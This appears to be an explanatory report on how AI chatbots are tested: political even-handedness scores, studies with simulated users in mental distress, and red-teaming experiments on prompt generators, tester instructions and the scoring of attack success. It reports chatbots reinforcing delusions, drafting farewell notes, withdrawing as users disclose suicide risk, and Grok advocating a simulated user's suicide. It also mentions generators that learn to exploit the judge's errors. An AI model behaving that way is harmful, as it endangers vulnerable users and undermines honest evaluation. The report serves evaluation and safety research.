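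Equal treatment is an odd goal when one side has the facts wrong. Suppose official figures show that violent crime fell last year. A user who asks for evidence that it fell should get a stronger answer than one who asks for evidence that it rose, but a judge looking for similar strength of evidence might mark the pair down. On an earlier version of Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides differently 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for Sonnet 4. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that far more than 3.3% of political questions have an answer that is at least directionally correct.

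Both developers have a partial reply. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every subject and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where more than one legitimate view exists. Under these principles, a model should not treat the crime question as a matter of opinion. But someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and that decision is often political.

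The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) argues that a chatbot isn't necessarily biased if people move towards a candidate after talking to it. The shift would be unacceptable if the chatbot had left out something important, but not if people had heard good arguments. The article also distinguishes persuasion that leads to true beliefs from persuasion that is fair, and a model could achieve either without the other.

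The paired score is evidence about fairness, but a chatbot could score perfectly while giving supporters of both parties the same wrong registration deadline. Accuracy needs a separate test with verified answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes one that covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about 63 contested races in the midterms. The products gave voters wrong and outdated information about voting and candidates, some much more often than others, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish.

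### The choice of topics and judge

Both tests are built around American politics, so a school in Belfast or Nairobi would have to write its own questions. OpenAI began with American English. It says early results suggest that the same forms of bias appear in other regions, but it gives no figures for those regions. Paired questions also suit a country with two dominant parties. With five parties there are ten possible pairings, and a test that compared only the two largest would not show whether a model neglects a smaller one.

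Even for American users, a developer's list can omit topics they need help with. Anthropic found that most people who discussed the midterms with Claude wanted information, but they were much more likely to want help choosing how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. A list of 150 national controversies is unlikely to include many of those. Anthropic invited three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression and political conversation. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Anthropic's decision to publish its prompts probably matters more than these consultations, because critics can swap in other topics and rerun the test.

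A judge model made by the same company as the model being tested may share that model's slant and fail to detect it. Anthropic checked for this by having other models score some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance because most pairs pass. Two judges that each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Agreement also can't rule out a slant that both judges learned from similar training text.

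GPT-5's and Claude's grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Claude's stricter grading seems closer to the purpose of the test, but Llama 4's score of 66% partly depends on which model did the grading.

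An alternative is to have people rate the answers for slant. Harrison (2025) reports a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. When told to be more neutral, many of the models gave answers that more users trusted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company by citing the Stanford data, in which raters found many other developers' models more slanted than Claude. He has also acknowledged that no model is balanced in every reply. However, perceived slant does not measure equal treatment, because a true statement can strike many people as partisan.

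### Outside tests and government rules

Independent paired tests of the newest models are still small. For *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, tested four models on 36 pairs of its own after Anthropic announced scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A judge from another developer rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This result gives no cause for alarm, but it can neither confirm nor refute the 99%, because even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. When the site repeated some of the pairs, it found stronger signs of uneven treatment by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than by Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

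Political pressure on developers has grown. An American executive order of July 2025 aims to stop federal agencies from buying ideologically slanted models, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". The order applies only to federal agencies, so a school district that wants a homework helper tested for slant has to require this in its own contract.

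## Simulated users in mental distress

Some outside researchers test chatbots with simulated users in distress instead of lists of questions, because the person matters most in these conversations and problems may not appear until ten messages in. Matched pairs of short requests suit political topics, where the content of an essay is more important than who asked for it.

Two groups ran large-scale tests with simulated users in mental distress in 2026. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presented SIM-VAIL, a framework for testing how chatbots treat users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and applied it to nine chatbots. In August, Transluce published results for 77 model variants from eight developers. In the table, an exchange is one message and the reply to it.

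| | SIM-VAIL | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 810 | More than 50,000 |
| Simulated users | 30 | 157 |
| Users' conditions | Depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, insecure attachment | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania |
| Length | 8 exchanges (median), 10 at most | About 10 exchanges on average |
| Scoring | 13 mental health risks, for every exchange and for the whole conversation | 14 behaviours |

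### How researchers build a simulated user

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each user a vulnerability and an intention. The vulnerabilities are the five conditions in the table, of which insecure attachment, a strong fear of being abandoned, is the least familiar. The intentions are six things that a person might want from the conversation:

- to hear that a belief is correct;
- to get permission for a risky step, such as stopping medication;
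- to get quick relief from a fear, or help in avoiding its cause;
- to feel close to the chatbot and rely on it;
- to hear that symptoms are nothing much;
- to have suffering or an extreme state treated as admirable.

Combining each vulnerability with each intention gives 30 profiles. The researchers wrote a brief for each one and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played the user. The brief called for a realistic tone and reasoning that fitted the symptoms. It also barred the user from asking outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not do well just by recognising a forbidden request. Each user had three separate conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 90 per chatbot.

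One of the researchers' examples is a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who fears contamination. Suppose this user asks whether touching a door handle could have made them ill. The chatbot replies, truthfully and kindly, that the risk is tiny. The user feels relieved for a few minutes, then asks about the tap, and later about the towel. By the sixth question, the chatbot's reassurance has become part of the compulsion and helps keep the user unwell, although each answer would pass a single-turn test. The researchers call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop.

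An earlier framework, VERA-MH, focuses on suicide. Bentley, Alexander and colleagues (2025), most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, gave each simulated user a fixed level of suicide risk, so testers know how much danger the chatbot should have noticed. Practising clinicians and academic experts wrote the rubric, which a second model applies to the finished conversations.

Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases. It defined its 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory and were identified by Transluce during its work.

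Transluce also had help that academic groups rarely get. According to Axios' *Study*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but no conversations. The scan covered one week, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported. Transluce then adjusted its simulated users to talk more like real users of these products. The simulated users should therefore best represent people who use ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce tested Grok and Chinese models with the same simulated users, although people may write differently to those models.

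### What the newest models still do

Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models helped users connect with human support significantly more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania much less, with the newest models doing so in roughly 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The differences among the newest models matter as much to a buyer as the improvement over older ones. These rates don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem, because so many of the simulated users were hard cases.

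Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because developers had already withdrawn them from their apps. Transluce acknowledges that this weakens the comparison with those models, since the versions most people used may have behaved differently.

Special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let Transluce compare current models in the apps and through the API. Apart from showing crisis banners, the apps were not generally safer. This is surprising because in Anthropic's own tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 did far better on claude.ai than on the API. The results could both be right, since the claude.ai prompt targets specific faults in conversations about suicide and self-harm and may do little for other kinds. Transluce looked across several developers and included users with psychosis and mania.

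Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models will still help write a story about suicide when the details suggest that the story is about the user. Transluce reasonably regards this as a grey area, since a chatbot that refused all fiction about suicide would fail many students and novelists. The model has to detect when a character's life matches what the user said earlier about their own, and Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't great at this.

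Farewell notes are less ambiguous. Axios listed them, along with creative writing, among the requests that most models were too willing to fulfil. Transluce's own summary is more reassuring. It describes only a few remaining cases of practical help with preparing for death, such as farewell notes.

Helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write a suicide note for them or add to a delusional story. This is a limited improvement on older models, which were more likely to produce the harmful content without expressing any concern. A test that gives each reply a single verdict can't record both parts. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, so it can record both helpful and harmful behaviour in the same conversation.

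*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Transluce's finding that referrals have increased is compatible with this, because the rate can rise substantially and still leave many people without a referral.

### How risk builds over a conversation

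The nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL, among them GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old, so their overall level of risk is mostly of historical interest, but the pattern within conversations is still useful. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a judge score each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, and the scores tended to rise as the conversation went on. In some conversations the scores stayed low throughout, in some they climbed gradually, in some they jumped after the first exchange and stayed high, and in some they rose and then fell again.

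The increase was steepest for users with mania or psychosis. It also started earlier and was sharper when users wanted closeness or admiration. Three combinations were especially risky: a depressed user who presented suffering as admirable, a manic user who played down the symptoms, and a user with psychosis who sought closeness to the chatbot. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally drew the least concerning replies, except when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. A tester who tried each condition with only one intention would miss much of this variation.

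The researchers also suggest that reducing one kind of harm can make another worse, but their evidence is indirect. One dimension, running from therapeutic to harmful, accounted for 62% of the variation among the 13 scores. A second, which separated dependence and reassurance from open hostility and stigma, accounted for less than 9%. The harms mostly rose and fell together, and the researchers did not retrain a chatbot to test whether reducing one harm increased another.

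Rising scores do not prove that the user and chatbot reinforce each other's behavior. A reviewer of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the *Nature Medicine* version of the SIM-VAIL study, pointed out that the chatbot might get worse whatever the user wrote. The researchers responded with an experiment. They searched each transcript for the first reply that scored at least 7 and was followed by another exchange, and found one in 518 of the 810 conversations. Only two of these were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining 516 made up 72% of the 720 conversations with the other eight chatbots.

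In the first version of the experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's preceding message to sound less certain and more open to help. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning, so its behaviour depended on what the user had just written. In the second version, they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Its next reply scored 0.68 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original branch, and after five exchanges the difference was still 0.42 points. One good reply therefore helps for a while, but the improvement is too small to fix the conversation.

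That effect may have been small partly because the simulated users were instructed to keep pursuing their intention. After a safer reply they pressed only slightly less hard, whereas some real people would have listened or closed the app.

Conversations in SIM-VAIL lasted at most ten exchanges. When the researchers extended those that had ended early, the average score rose by only 5%. Ten exchanges is still short, though, and the same reviewer noted that some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

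A preprint of April 2026 from the City University of New York and King's College London went further by simulating a delusional user over 116 turns. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* covers its results for five models. The safer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude, became more cautious as the conversation went on. GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on the delusion, and Claude urged the user to log off. Grok and GPT-4o became less cautious, and Grok eventually advocated the simulated user's suicide.

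Longer conversations therefore do not weaken every model's safeguards. A plausible explanation is that each message gives a model that detects warning signs more evidence that something is wrong, while a model that has accepted the delusion builds up a longer record of agreement to stay consistent with. However, the study used one persona, and the models might have responded differently to a user with depression.

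### Subtle cues and withdrawal

Some failures depend more on how plainly the user speaks than on the length of the conversation. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, May 2026) reported tests by Mpathic, a for-profit Seattle company that AI labs pay for its services. Its clinicians wrote and led role plays about suicide and eating disorders with six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers when the risk was explicit, but struggled when the user only hinted at it or it emerged over a long conversation. The pupil's remark to the homework helper about a friend who skips lunch is a hint of this kind.

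A chatbot can also respond to signs of danger by withdrawing. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes how Judd and colleagues (2026) recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client had seven facts to disclose, all known risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a previous attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants disclosed these facts in a randomised order and in their own words, and they read and annotated each reply from the chatbot before writing the next message.

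Across 829 annotated replies, the chatbot invited less conversation as signs of risk accumulated, whereas clinicians would want it to invite more. A disengaged reply would still pass a rubric that covers only harmful content, because it contains nothing dangerous.

SIM-VAIL penalises the opposite fault, encouraging dependence. A good chatbot keeps the person talking without becoming the only one they talk to. A test that measures only one of these faults will reward developers who overcorrect and produce the other.

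The therapists' role plays don't depend on a model's ability to imitate a patient, but they take a lot of time. In sessions of about ninety minutes, 43 volunteers spent more than 60 hours collecting 829 replies from one chatbot. SIM-VAIL produced over 6,000 replies and Transluce about half a million, which neither could have done with human testers.

### How realistic the simulated users are

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated whether they could imagine a real person typing the simulated users' messages to a chatbot. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5, and 80% were 4 or 5.

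This is good evidence that single messages are plausible, but weaker evidence about whole conversations, because the doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time. They also knew that a language model had written the message, so nobody tested whether they could tell simulated patients from real ones. Doctors know how patients speak in a consulting room, but the same people may write differently to a chatbot.

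The profiles are also simplified, because the researchers built them from the core features of each condition and did not vary age, education or culture. A thirteen-year-old with depression may be irritable, joke about being depressed, and use slang that a model trained mostly on adult writing reproduces badly. The researchers acknowledge that conversations with such users could contain risks that SIM-VAIL misses, and they describe their results as a lower bound. That description is fair for the range of problems but less so for their frequency, because simulated users who press their point for ten exchanges could make failures look more common than they are.

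Transluce was better able to check its simulated users because, besides using human labelling and automated diagnostics, it could compare them with data on how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Other researchers avoid simulation by replaying real transcripts to new models.

Most people who bring a worry to a chatbot are not in an emergency. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, which leaves a gap in knowledge of everyday conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to build a benchmark that covers a wider range. Students using a homework helper will bring up a row with a parent or dread of an exam far more often than they will show signs of mania.

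### Whether clinicians agree with the judge and with one another

Automated judges do well on easy cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their judge on conversations already known to be high or low in risk, and it separated the two groups almost perfectly. Scores from two judges built on different models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, also had a correlation of 0.9.

Agreement with people was lower. The 27 doctors gave 491 safety ratings to 375 replies, without knowing which chatbot had written them or how the judge had scored them. Doctors' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with those of other doctors who rated the same reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* concludes that the judge agrees with clinicians at least as reliably as they agree with each other.

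That is correct, but it does not put the judge at the limit of what is possible. Suppose each doctor's rating is a shared clinical view plus some personal noise. A judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would then have a correlation with a single doctor of

√0.41 ≈ 0.64

The judge's 0.49 is about three quarters of that, so on this assumption it captures much, but not all, of what doctors have in common.

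The doctors' disagreement is a bigger difficulty than the judge's error. The researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two raters give the same score, and it came to only 0.31. Averaging several doctors helps. With *k* doctors per reply, the reliability of their average is

0.31*k* / (1 + 0.31(*k* − 1))

A study would need nine doctors rating each reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard. In this study, 271 of the 375 replies had only one rater.

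More specific questions seem to produce more agreement. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had a judge decide whether a reply showed a defined behaviour, and then asked experts to review some of the decisions. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Their kappa, which removes the agreement to be expected by chance, was 0.667:

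kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so little of the agreement comes from one verdict being far more common than the other. The comparison with SIM-VAIL is rough, because a majority vote of experts is more consistent than one doctor's judgment and ImpactBench covers many subjects besides mental health. But raters can judge whether a reply named a crisis line more consistently than they can score its safety from 1 to 10. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) does a similar check of VERA-MH's rubric, comparing its safety ratings with those of expert clinicians.

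Some of the disagreement is about how to treat patients, and no rubric or extra rater will resolve it. Another SIM-VAIL reviewer, who works on digital therapies, objected that validating feelings and treating experiences as normal are central to good therapy for psychosis. Watching anxiously for every sign of relapse can make a relapse more likely, so playing down a symptom is sometimes right. The researchers revised their paper to separate behaviour that is wrong in almost any context, such as enabling self-harm, from behaviour whose effect depends on context and repetition.

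The scoring may also be biased, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, scored the individual replies, and was itself found to be the safest of the nine chatbots. One reviewer noticed that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. This could make Claude look safer than it was in a close result, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as two conversations in 90 against 516 in 720.

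### How independent the testers are

Transluce describes its study as independent, but it depended on developers for data, access and, less directly, money. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received no money from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations. The policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control.

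The policy follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps because it lets donors keep stakes in AI companies undisclosed and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An evaluator who fears losing future access has a reason to be lenient, even if no one mentions the possibility.

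That hope is realistic in Transluce's case. Less than three months after the mental health report, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project for its staff to work at OpenAI's offices and assess the company's internal alignment tests. The project concerns deception and manipulation rather than mental health, but it requires OpenAI's consent.

The published results show no obvious favouritism. Anthropic employees are Transluce's largest disclosed group of donors from the industry, but Transluce lists Claude Opus 4, along with GPT-4o, among the three older models that reinforced delusions most often. SIM-VAIL also has a tie to the industry, as one of its two corresponding authors works at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft's Copilot was not among the nine chatbots it tested.

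Outsiders can check much of Transluce's work. It has released the transcripts, the personas, the rubrics and more than a million judging results, along with a template of its agreements with the developers. A sceptical clinician could rescore a few hundred conversations in a week or two. The patterns from real chats are harder to verify, because Transluce has published a dataset that describes them but only OpenAI and Anthropic can compare it with the conversations it came from.

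## How the topic list, the instructions and the scoring change what a red team finds

Transluce and the SIM-VAIL researchers each chose their own simulated users and criteria for scoring the conversations. Such choices can change a result nearly as much as switching to a different chatbot. Several recent experiments have measured this by testing the same chatbots while varying the topics, the testers' instructions or the scoring method.

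### Who writes the topic list

Most tests start from a list of risks, and a fairly narrow group of people writes the lists that others reuse. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, seeking out people whose data and papers others use most. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and one was still at high school. Only three worked in industry, so the interviews are poor evidence about in-house teams at large developers.

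Ten of the 22 reused existing collections of prompts. Testing with the same prompts as an earlier paper makes the comparison fairer, but a borrowed collection comes with its own definition of harm, which the interviewees rarely questioned. It may also cover less than its size suggests. One interviewee found that a popular collection listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of the entries reworded the same few.

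People who select or write their own prompts also rely on personal judgment. One interviewee favoured prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another was building a collection about social stigmas and kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Both decisions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the final success rate would not know about them.

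The interviewees often did not specify whose risk they were measuring. They tested for a generic population, and most of the lists they used had no categories for risks specific to children. A homework helper could therefore pass a widely used test without being asked the kind of question a thirteen-year-old would ask.

### Prompts written by a model

Developers can also have a language model, called a generator, write the prompts, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022, and let it find the subjects itself. Training makes the generator more likely to write prompts like those a judge scored as successes.

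A generator scored only on whether its prompts succeed soon narrows its range. Once prompts on one subject work, it writes more of them and tries other subjects less often, even though those might work too. A generator that happened to find a homework helper's weakness on dieting could write thousands of prompts about dieting and none about bullying. Its success rate would be high, but the developers would learn about only one fault.

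Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in *RedTopic* and found that a generator trained mainly for success kept writing about hackers. Another generator, CALM, also earned rewards for varied wording but kept writing about assassins, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that a generator trained on a general safety classifier's verdicts may provoke nothing but profanity, even if the classifier can detect much else. They list their goals in advance and report success for each one.

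To reward breadth, Ding and colleagues needed a measure that responds to subject more than wording. They used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that has learned to sort harmful content by type. It converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of similar harms point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for a perfect match. For each successful attack:

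topic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity to the *k* most similar successful attacks

The researchers averaged this score over all successful attacks. Multiplied by 100, the average was between 10.9 and 15.2 for three sets of prompts that shared a template but covered many subjects, and between 2.6 and 5.3 for three sets that varied the template but stuck to one subject. Ranking the sets by an ordinary measure of sentence similarity mostly reversed the order.

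The scores still depend on the classifier. With a different one, a set of prompts only about economic harm scored higher than all three mixed sets. If a classifier puts eating disorders and suicide in the same category, a generator that covers both may also score little higher than one that covers only one of them.

Ding and colleagues' prompt generator, RedTopic, starts from everyday text such as a Reddit post. It is rewarded for eliciting a harmful reply, moving to a new subject and staying close to the original text. The researchers combine competing rewards with a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low whenever either part is low. A prompt that scored 0.9 for success and 0.1 for topic diversity would get 0.18 rather than the ordinary average of 0.5, so the generator gains little by repeating a subject that works.

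The table compares it with the other two generators on two targets.

| Generator | Main rewards | Attack success, GPT-4o | Topic diversity, GPT-4o | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Success | 37.7% | 2.1 | 74.7% |
| CALM | Success and varied wording | 82.7% | 1.1 | 62.7% |
| RedTopic | Success, varied wording and varied subjects | 23.6% | 13.9 | 42.6% |

Of the three generators, RedTopic succeeded least often against both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 but covered a much wider range of topics. Which model looks safer also depends on the generator. CALM's results make GPT-4o look less safe than DeepSeek-R1, while the other two generators' results show the opposite.

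Even RedTopic's own settings made a large difference. Against GPT-4o, its success rate fell to 6.7% and its topic diversity rose to 28.3 when it worked from general risk categories instead of everyday text. When the researchers dropped the reward for staying close to the text, the success rate rose to 61.8% and topic diversity fell to 2.8.

Ding and colleagues report that RedTopic identifies 50% more distinct weaknesses by topic than earlier methods in 100 attempts. That figure combines the success rate with average diversity and doesn't count separate faults, so developers can't use it to estimate how many faults they need to fix. The experiments also used only single-turn prompts, on models from 2024 and 2025. A generator like this could help a school find risks that nobody had listed, but the school would still need its own list of subjects that pupils are likely to raise.

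### The testers' instructions

The instructions given to red teams have varied widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and the rest by software. Some instructions were a single sentence, and others ran to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others never defined a harmful answer. Several published reports did not describe the instructions.

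The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. For each harm, it wrote a broad version, a narrower one and one that named a specific example, which made 45 variants.

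The same model then used each variant to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five open-weight models. A single judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or more as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
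| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The rows for individual harms support avoiding moderately specific instructions only for psychological harm, although the bottom row suggests avoiding them in general. For psychological harm, naming a specific harm raised the success rate by almost seven points over the moderately specific version. For autonomy and physical harm, the broadest instructions had the highest success rate. Each column has only one example per harm, so different examples might have changed the pattern.

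The effect also depended on the target model. Attacks based on broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, while those based on either narrower version succeeded about 5% of the time. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals triggered by explicit mention of severe harms. GLM-5.2 would have looked much safer to a tester who used only narrow instructions than to one who used only broad ones.

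Success rates also varied with other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones. These findings are weaker than those on specificity because the examples and definitions came with the original five texts and the researchers did not vary them separately, so some other difference between the texts could explain the gaps.

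Feffer and colleagues also estimated that changing the type of harm typically multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, while changing the target model multiplied them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21% respectively. The estimates are rough because they cover only three types of harm and five targets, but they suggest that the subject of a test matters nearly as much as the model. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or as the target.

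The experiment had no human testers. A definition of harm might make a language model more cautious about writing an attack, but a school counsellor might use the same definition to look more carefully.

### What counts as a success

The final choice is how to score the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let their classifier or judge determine what counted as harm.

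The researchers scored the same answers with eight methods from those papers to see how much the choice of method mattered. The answers came from two older Llama models from Meta, tested on 520 harmful requests with two attacks. Wan labelled the 1,040 answers from one attack by hand and counted 48 successes. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer counted as a success if the model agreed and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the answer had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count.

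The table shows how five of the eight methods scored these 1,040 answers. Each method's total is the 48 successes, minus those it missed, plus the answers it wrongly counted as successes.

| Scoring method | Successes missed | Wrongly counted | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | – | – | 48 | 4.6% |
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 7 | 27 | 68 | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier: a clear case of what the user requested | 21 | 6 | 33 | 3.2% |
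| OpenAI's moderation tool: harmful text, whatever the request | 35 | 45 | 58 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, harm score of 3 or more out of 5 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no under written criteria | 9 | 8 | 47 | 4.5% |

The highest rate is about twice the lowest for the same answers. A correct total can also be misleading. GPT-4o's harm scores gave exactly the same rate as the hand labels, but only because 16 missed successes cancelled out 16 false alarms. If a developer used those scores to decide what to fix, a third of the items on their list would be wrong.

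When successes are rare, even a small share of false alarms substantially inflates the measured success rate. The search for refusal phrases wrongly counted 27 of the 992 harmless answers (2.7%) as successes, and those 27 errors equalled more than half the true number of successes.

This method is especially unsuitable for conversations about suicide. Its list of refusal phrases includes "I'm sorry", so a reply that said sorry for the user's pain and then gave dangerous advice would count as safe. It would also count a warm, careful reply as a successful attack if the reply contained none of the phrases. Classifiers that detect offensive language can also miss harmful replies. Wan and colleagues tried one that flagged three of the 1,040 answers and none of the 48 successful attacks, because most of the harmful answers were politely worded.

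The score threshold for counting a success also affects the result. When the researchers counted only the maximum harm score of 5, a convention in some earlier papers, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3%. Another GPT-4o judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave success rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every threshold they tried, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

Two of the scoring methods gave opposite results on which model was safer. Wan scored the responses by hand and found little difference, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Most of its false alarms for Llama-3 were refusals, many of which mentioned the bomb or weapon that the model was declining to help with.

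Larger differences depended less on the choice of judge. The second attack was far more effective by all eight methods, although their success rates for Llama-3 ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%. The choice of judge is therefore most likely to change a conclusion when two models have similar scores, as many current ones do.

Judges can also be inconsistent. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a judge model sometimes gave the same prompt different scores. A generator trained on a judge's scores may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. Ding and colleagues reduced this risk by having five judges vote on the final results, although one of the five had also supplied the training scores.

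The hand labels are also imperfect, because one person made them. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Similarly, a computer scientist may not notice that a kind reply encourages an eating disorder. The 520 requests came from a general collection of harmful requests, so the experiment does not show how much these methods would disagree about self-harm.

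### What testers need to disclose

Two published success rates are comparable only if readers can check that the tests measured the same thing. Testers should therefore report:

- **The target:** the model version, the system prompt, and whether they tested the finished app or the API.
- **The subjects:** the list of risks, who chose it, where the prompts came from, and a separate result for each risk.
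- **The instructions:** the full text given to human testers, simulated users or generators, along with who the testers were and how long they had.
- **The attempts:** the number of requests or conversations, their length, and how many tries each request got.
- **The scoring:** the definition of success, the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its errors on a hand-labelled sample of each target's answers.

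Publishing the full instructions may help people who want to misuse a model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that testers who withhold the instructions for this reason should at least describe their main features, such as length, specificity, examples and definitions of harm. A vendor could also show the full text to a school district in confidence.

Without these details, a buyer can't tell whether a difference as large as 3.2% versus 6.5% comes from the products or the scoring. The same problem arises when a developer updates its own test, as Anthropic did between its April and June cards.

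Disclosure lets a buyer see that two tests differ, but it can't make their results comparable. A school district choosing between two homework helpers would do better to run the same prompts on both, score the answers with the same judges, and have a subject expert read the answers the judges disagree on. That reading need not take long. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight scoring methods gave different results on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 successes.

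## ChatGPT for Teens tested before and after its launch

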